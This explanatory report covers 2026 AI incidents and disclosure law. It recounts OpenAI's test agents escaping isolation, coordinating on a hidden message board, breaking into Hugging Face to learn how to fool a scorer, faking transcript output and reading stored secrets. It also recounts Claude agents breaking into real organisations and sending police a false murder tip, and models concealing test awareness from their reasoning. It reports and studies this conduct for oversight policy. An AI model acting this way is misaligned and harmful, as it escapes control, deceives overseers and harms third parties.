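Developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning trace (also called its chain of thought), because doing so may teach the model to hide its plans.

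In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it had accidentally trained against the chain of thought of some of its models. The code that scored Claude Mythos Preview's work had access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the disclosure.

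Nobody had reported any misbehaviour resulting from the error. The disclosure was still useful, because anyone who investigates these models now knows to trust their written reasoning less. One reader of Redwood's post noticed that, according to Anthropic, the error was confined to certain kinds of task, such as office work, and wondered whether the reasoning would look different on unaffected tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic would have thought of that test without this detail.

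Redwood, an AI safety research group, also concluded that Anthropic's development process was inadequate, because the company had previously disclosed a separate, much smaller error of the same kind. Redwood suggested that someone read 100 random samples of what the scoring code received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding no faulty ones in 100 samples is about 1 in 4,000, so this check would almost certainly have caught the larger error. It would probably have missed the smaller one, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

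OpenAI then found a similar fault in its own training and showed Redwood a draft of its report. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's claim that the fault had probably done little damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's training attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the chain of thought did not measurably change the grader's scores, and that the model's reasoning remained about as informative as before on the company's usual test.

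Redwood initially couldn't evaluate some of the main claims because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions, and Redwood judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the fault had caused.

The remaining concern is very rare behaviour. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, that would be 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. Whether so few attempts could have this effect depends partly on how much training OpenAI did in total. OpenAI treats that number as commercially sensitive, so Redwood couldn't finish the calculation.

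This account came closer than the developers' other accounts to letting outsiders diagnose a fault. Redwood needed an early draft, detailed discussions and a company willing to answer questions. It still wrote that the published evidence wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### What published test results leave out

Developers can use published results to warn each other that a method of diagnosis is getting weaker. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind the test that Redwood discussed, gives several reasons to expect chains of thought to become less informative. Developers may reward shorter reasoning, larger models may need less of it, and models with new designs may not write out their reasoning at all. The paper also lists accidental training pressure, which both companies later reported. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*,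 Guan, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code, so other researchers can run much of the test themselves.

Anthropic published a more specific warning about Mythos Preview. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic found internal signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural testing that the model suspected a test but hadn't written this in its reasoning. Somebody who read only the chain of thought would have missed these cases. The finding also makes good test results harder to interpret, since a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

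System cards are much less informative about causes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages, but only about one page covers training data and process. That page describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and machine-made text, and says further training aimed to align the model with Anthropic's published principles. A description this general wouldn't help anyone trace a habit like the goblins to a particular reward.

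Summary figures can hide a problem even when the developer has tested for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low overall rate could conceal a large change in one behaviour. Developers could avoid this by publishing results for each behaviour.

A failure that nobody tested for won't appear in the results, however much detail the developer publishes. Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos Preview card that formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of a model's character, so it added a section of striking outputs that its staff had noticed while using the model. The collection is unsystematic and the company chooses what goes into it, but staff can use it to record a behaviour before anyone has designed a test for it. Before OpenAI released the new GPT-4o, the best warning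 anyone had was its testers' vague feeling that the model was slightly off.

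## What did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 show about disclosure?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download. People at OpenAI had seen clear warnings beforehand. OpenAI announced its role eight days after the break-in ended. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for something similar and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

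These companies have published unusually precise dates, which show where the time went between the first warnings and the first public statements.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

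When OpenAI reconstructed the events for its technical report of 26 August, it found that the isolation had begun to fail in May. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and began to reply, using a shared piece of software as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team saw some of this access and an agent using the message board.

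On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared software. After finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, responders took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling this incident didn't know about the message board or realise why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the people who answered the June alert had identified it only eight days earlier. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board and were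 back on the internet.

OpenAI handled the software flaw much better, reporting it to the software's maker on 6 July, the day after responders found the damage. Security teams have a well-practised routine for reporting software flaws, but OpenAI had no such routine for agents that communicated without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. The nuclear regulator had made a similar mistake with Davis-Besse when it filed the event under "valve malfunction" and overlooked what the operators had done.

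The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion publicly three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that the company didn't know which model was behind it, and that the company had told law enforcement.

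On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. On 19 July, another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate an ExploitGym run, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

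Each company held part of the evidence, and once they shared it, they matched it in about a day. Hugging Face's public statement was much less useful for attribution because it didn't include the server name or any other detail OpenAI could have recognised. If Hugging Face already had the name on 16 July, and had sent it privately to the large AI developers, OpenAI might have identified its agents three or four days sooner.

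Those days mattered because the agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. They did this more than two and a half hours after that day's alert and almost three hours before staff began to stop the runs.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first diagnosis, in its statement of 21 July, was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had come to much the same view. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, calls the entire intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it couldn't read their reasoning, which was in OpenAI's records.

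OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR (a research organisation that tests AI systems) and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

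They also found that the agents could already produce the answers. An agent completes an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

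The agents were trying to get around a check that didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

OpenAI hasn't fully adopted this diagnosis. Its 26 August summary described the agents' reasoning about the scorer but still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. The two accounts partly overlap. Greenblatt's (2026) own short summary of the review also lists finding solutions to particular tasks, but among the agents' less common reasons for joining in.

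The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the agents had only been looking for answers, a developer could have reduced the incentive to cheat by using tests whose solutions aren't stored anywhere online. That would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate. A developer also has to protect the scorer and the records of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked output from at least one command. The fakes they found were all small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

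According to OpenAI's report, some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, because it isn't always possible to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Any developer can use this finding without knowing OpenAI's trade secrets, by looking for tasks that its own models never solve and either removing them or giving the agents an acceptable way to give up.

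The training also seems to have played a part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment when the intended tools were missing or broken. They sometimes received a reward for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and got full credit. OpenAI says this may have contributed to what the main model later did. That model had also been in training while the first message board was active, so the decision to let things run in May and June may have done harm beyond the missed warning. Outsiders could not have discovered this without OpenAI's training records, and none have checked it.

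### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood would investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated.

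The outside researchers could not examine why the tests continued after the alert of 27 June, although the alert fell within the dates they had been given. The only detailed account of the decision to continue is OpenAI's, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before OpenAI published it.

The terms of publication also favoured OpenAI. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the researchers to 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

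Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigators of the TWA crash did not face this pressure, because they did not depend on the aviation regulator to invite them back.

More access improved the review. On their first visit, the researchers had only a few hundred transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They assumed that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing on the message board, referred to a stage of some project. On their third visit, with a much larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days it first offered, the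 published account might not have included this.

Even then, the investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from repeating the events with one detail changed. Being able to do so is one of the few advantages AI investigators have over doctors. They also had to use AI to read most of the transcripts, and warn that it was often unreliable. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models and analyse the training data.

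Reporters and other outsiders put pressure on OpenAI from the beginning. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) published a list of unanswered questions, including which models were involved, what task they had been given and why they had chosen Hugging Face. It also mentioned 13 points that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had posted for OpenAI to address. Five days later, Greenblatt was inside OpenAI as one of the three investigators. By 26 August, 36 days after the company's first statement, OpenAI or the outside researchers had answered most of Fortune's questions.

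Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report still left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The report also contained none of the code and system evidence that Hugging Face had published in its own detailed account on 29 July. The missing prompt could matter a good deal, because Anthropic concluded that its own agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems they could attack. METR and Redwood had agreed to answer questions that included what the agents' instructions were, so OpenAI did at least let outsiders look at them.

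OpenAI's early statements could also sound more reassuring than its later ones. On 28 July it said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) noted the next day that other OpenAI models might still have taken part. In August, OpenAI added that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as its upcoming model Astra, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. Both statements can be true, since the second concerns a different target and a different version of the model. But a customer who read only the first would have had less reason to worry about Astra.

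It was also unclear at first whether OpenAI had told the federal government. The National (2026) asked on 23 July and had received no answer from the company. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve its documents. An official with subpoena power can demand dated records of what staff knew on 27 June and why they let the run continue. OpenAI had not invited METR and Redwood to judge those questions.

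### Did one disclosure lead others to look?

Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it started its review in response to OpenAI's statement. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

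The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models then treated real organisations as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

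Nobody seems to have noticed the break-ins at the time. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the internet access, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions. Without Anthropic's search, they might never have found out.

The break-ins were rare, which helps to explain why Anthropic had missed them. Only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed involved one. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic knew to search for runs in which a model had reached the internet. Among the AI cases, this is the clearest example of one developer's disclosure helping another find a failure it hadn't known about, and it took three days.

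Anthropic might have checked eventually anyway, and it had an obvious interest in presenting itself as the company that went looking. But it also published some unflattering facts. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been misinformed. Yet it also reports that in one incident, an older model recognised in all four runs that its target was real and continued anyway. The wrong setting explains how Claude got onto the internet, but it doesn't fully explain why that model continued.

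Outsiders couldn't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and said it couldn't yet publish others without exposing the organisations involved. US congressman Casar (2026) had asked for the logs and for the number of times in the past year that a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised environment. In September he complained that the company had supplied neither. Anthropic was also talking to METR about an outside review that would include access to all the transcripts.

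Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, revealed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure played some part, but Meta could also have found its case independently and felt more able to disclose it after two competitors had disclosed theirs. Even that would be a benefit of disclosure, since one reason companies don't report is that they fear their competitors will stay silent.

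Hugging Face's statement of 16 July also revealed that the leading commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had switched to an open-weight model that it could run itself. Five days later, OpenAI said it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more use of its models. Other potential victims learned that they should have a usable model ready before an attack.

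### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July review missed at least one incident. On 18 July, five days before the review began, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

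The false tip came from a different kind of test, in which the model interacted with randomly chosen websites. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't explicitly told it not to fill in forms. The July review covered cybersecurity tests in which a model might have escaped onto the internet, so a test that used the internet on purpose wasn't an obvious place to look.

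A search that starts from someone else's failure will mostly find failures of the same kind. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find break-ins, but it gave Anthropic little reason to wonder whether its models were sending false information to the police.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October, along with others. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reported that the company's agents had also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, which the department didn't process because they were all incomplete. The police system had marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic described the real-world effects as minimal, which seems right, but these near misses are worrying because a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

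The reason for this second search is less clear. OpenAI had already reported unexpected activity by its agents on the websites of US agencies, including the Census Bureau, according to the Russian news site The Insider. That report may have led Anthropic to look for the same thing, but the similar subject is weak evidence that it did.

Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, at the request of some of them. The Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly, and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes them calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". They objected to both the time Anthropic took to detect the incident and the time it took to report it.

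Outside researchers also found cases. The Insider reports that Transluce, a research lab, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that appeared to belong to OpenAI. In September, OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls this hack the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

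### Where the time went

Three of these cases have dates precise enough to compare. Days are counted from the start of the event. Anthropic gives only the month for its earliest break-in, so that row shows a range.

| Event | Happened | Developer found out | Developer told those affected | Developer went public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (day 9) | 20 July (day 9) | 21 July (day 10) |
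| Earliest of Claude's three break-ins | April | 24 July (day 85–114) | 27 July (day 88–117) | 30 July (day 91–120) |
| Claude sent a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September (day 72) | 5–9 October (day 79–83) | 9 October (day 83) |

In all three cases, 87% to 95% of the time between the break-in and the developer's announcement passed before the developer knew about the break-in. Each developer told the public within 11 days of finding out.

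A strict reporting deadline that started when the developer found out would therefore have made only a small difference. If the companies had had to notify those affected within 24 hours, Anthropic would have contacted the victims of its break-ins two days earlier and the police six to ten days earlier. Hugging Face would have gained nothing, because it had already stopped the attack when OpenAI notified it, on the same day OpenAI discovered its own connection to the attack.

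These dates come from the companies, or from what they told other people. OpenAI's date is 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, its responders had known for more than three weeks that agents were communicating without permission and moving through its network. If their knowledge counts as the company's, OpenAI found out about the problem two weeks before the break-in.

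### Would a duty to report have helped?

On one reading, OpenAI should have been required to tell someone outside the company about the warnings. A duty to report near misses could have applied on 27 June, or even in late May. With a 24-hour deadline, a report on the June alert would have gone out 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day deadline, like California's for most critical incidents, that report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. A report on the late May observation would have been due by about 10 June under the 15-day deadline, a month before the attack.

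An earlier warning could have helped other developers more than Hugging Face. Anthropic needed only three days to find its break-ins once it knew what to look for. If OpenAI had told other companies on 28 June that agents were escaping from their test environments, Anthropic might have found its earlier incidents more than three weeks sooner and tightened its tests before any later incidents happened.

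On the other reading, the warnings never got out of OpenAI, and a duty to report to outsiders wouldn't have applied to them. As far as the staff knew, nobody outside the company had been harmed by 27 June, and most legal definitions of an incident require serious harm. (Whether any law covered these particular events is a separate question.) The people on call knew far more than a regulator would have, and they still decided the run could continue. If they had sent a short report about odd network activity during a security test, which they thought unimportant, an official could easily have filed it without following up.

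OpenAI's own remedies fit this second reading, because they are about getting warnings from one part of the company to another. The company admits that "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier. It is now writing rules for which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may decide to pause a test.

The second reading is more convincing for the weeks before the break-in. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but the leaders who rebuilt the software in July still didn't know about it. An outside agency would have had to understand the danger better than OpenAI's staff did, with less information. The Anthropic cases also fit this reading. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at Anthropic knew about the break-ins or the false tip until the company searched its records, so it had nothing to report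 before then. A duty to search the records regularly would have shortened those delays much more than a duty to report.

Still, a reporting rule can affect what happens inside a company even if no official reads the report. Someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the June alert met the definition, and would probably have asked a manager or a lawyer. As a result, the people in charge might have learned about the message board before they rebuilt the software and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. For this to work, the definition would have to cover an agent that leaves its permitted environment without harming anyone, because that was all anyone at OpenAI had seen on 27 June.

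## What must developers report by law?

California's frontier AI law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The research organisation GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that OpenAI did notify European Union authorities. The public heard about the break-in because the two companies chose to publish what they knew.

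Several governments now require AI developers to report incidents, but their laws mostly cover disasters. Nobody died or was injured in the 2026 break-ins.

### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Governor Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register before that date (Infobae, 2026). Both laws concern models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to identify the largest models. They place the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

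The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can meet those duties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Any developer of a frontier model | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers of the most capable models, which the EU says pose "systemic risk" |
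| What they must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | "Serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, plus a separate 24-hour warning if there is such a risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
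| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour warnings, an authority such as the police | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour warnings, an authority such as the police | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework, reports on its models and, from 2027, a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | The company's safety framework and reports on its models | A summary of the training data |
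| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

(A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks.)

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, and the clock can start sooner. It starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that give it reason to believe one has. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by taking weeks to agree on what happened.

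California's law requires a report to include only the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could therefore leave out the model's exact version, its instructions and the logs, which investigators would need to work out what went wrong. The developer may send more information later but doesn't have to.

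Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. The California office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from anyone else. A company whose systems were attacked might at first know more than the developer, as Hugging Face did, but the office would not have to review its report.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes developers explain how they trained a model. Before a company releases a new or substantially modified model, New York requires it to publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results. This rule might have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o, but only if OpenAI had considered the update substantial. Even then, the report wouldn't have needed to mention the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI later blamed for the flattery. The EU's training-data summary wouldn't have helped much either,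 because it doesn't cover what the developer rewarded.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers (2026), a news site for the payments industry, it adds independent audits of whether developers comply with safety requirements. Audits could find failures a company has missed, such as the break-ins that went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for months. But auditors may mostly check whether the company followed its written procedures, and never search the test records for unexpected failures.

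The EU also has reporting duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so its duties for general-purpose models are the ones that matter for now.

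The code of practice for those models also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That rule fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in California's law, and may help explain why OpenAI notified the EU. But GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation after a report.

### Applying SB 53 to the Hugging Face break-in

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and two of those three require death or bodily injury.

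A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their theft or modification, only if this causes death or bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody, so this rule did not require a report, whatever the agents took.

A developer must also report harm that results from a "catastrophic risk," a term the law reserves for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing suggests that the break-in cost Hugging Face anything close to $1 billion.

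Loss of control of a frontier model sounds like a much better match, since most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But a developer must report it only if it also causes death or bodily injury.

The only kind of reportable incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

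The state's conclusion is most questionable here. The outside investigators found that some agents had faked output in their own transcripts, and that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations arguably doesn't apply.

A lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably respond that the known fakes were small and that fooling a scorer isn't quite the same as getting around the company's monitoring. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is also vague enough that sensible people could disagree about whether an attack on one company meets it.

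Those investigators also found much of the evidence of deception by searching the transcripts closely. SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches this closely may never discover anything it has to report.

Anthropic's cases fit even less well. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and its 20 incomplete visa applications injured nobody. If they deceived anyone, they deceived the police and the State Department rather than Anthropic.

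New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have changed any of this. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version of the RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An early version set an even higher bar of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Attempts to widen the definition

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down in an emergency, and clearer legal liability for harm. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

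It is hard to know whether this would have prevented the break-in. An auditor at OpenAI in June might have asked why agents were leaving each other messages, or might have decided, as the on-call staff did, that the test could continue. The threat of liability might have made the staff more careful.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

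The duty to monitor is probably the best part of the proposal, because most of the delay in the 2026 cases came before the developer knew that anything had happened. The word "could" also helps, since it might cover some near misses. But the definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly and leaves out most other surprises, such as when Claude filled in a public form on a police website without bypassing any security controls.

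On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations they published in November would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about failures that a company never reported.

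The official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), puts more emphasis on independent testing and on a power to order dangerous models shut down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that after any such order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This is closer to what aviation investigators do than anything in SB 53, but it would happen only after an emergency, so the state would not learn from near misses this way.

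The recommendations aren't binding, and state legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. As of early December, though, California's definition still left out the Hugging Face break-in, and a 48-hour deadline would not apply to events outside that definition.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the same week the recommendations came out. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, so the lawsuit may reveal more about the summer of 2026 than SB 53 has.

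### What California has learned so far

California does not seem to have published how many incident reports it has received, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of the reports every year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

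The first summary may not contain much. So few companies train frontier models that a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the developer. The summary could well list no incidents at all, since the year's best-known events fell outside the law. Readers then couldn't tell whether no serious incidents had happened, companies had failed to report them, or the definition had excluded them.

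The office can send individual reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't list other developers as recipients. Anthropic began searching for its own break-ins in response to OpenAI's public statement. If OpenAI had sent the same information only to the state, Anthropic might not have learned of it until the yearly summary, or at all.

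*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing the law, is more favourable. Scott Singer led the study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He and his colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence, so that governments don't have to choose between regulating too early and waiting too long. Companies decide how to manage their risks and disclose what they do, and officials check their claims.

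Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step". They argue that its effects will depend on California's early choices, including which companies the law covers, how detailed the safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort through information about incidents. They also say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

That last point seems to be the law's main weakness so far. The law was meant to produce evidence about AI risks, but it did not require a report on the year's most informative failure. The published frameworks and model reports may still have been useful in other ways.

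After finishing their work on the study, one of its writers joined Anthropic and another joined the Office of Emergency Services.

### What the federal government requires

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, as the news outlet CNA explained in September 2026. Some older laws could apply to particular cases:

- Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies in July, though Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.
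- Every state requires companies to notify people about certain leaks of personal information. An agent that breaks into a system without exposing such information would not trigger these laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misleads people about the safety of its products. This might discourage false statements, but it does not create a general duty to report incidents.

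A company that notices something alarming in a test can therefore often keep quiet without breaking any federal law.

The White House took a harder line after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. On 9 October, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in a statement that notifying the authorities and repairing the harm were not optional, and called this a critical national security duty. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* quotes the statement in Polish. The statement did not specify what penalties companies would face, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was also unclear how the government would check compliance.

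A White House statement can't create a legal duty by itself. Companies still have reasons to comply, because they want government contracts and don't want to antagonize the administration. But they have less reason to report a failure if they think nobody will find out about it.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

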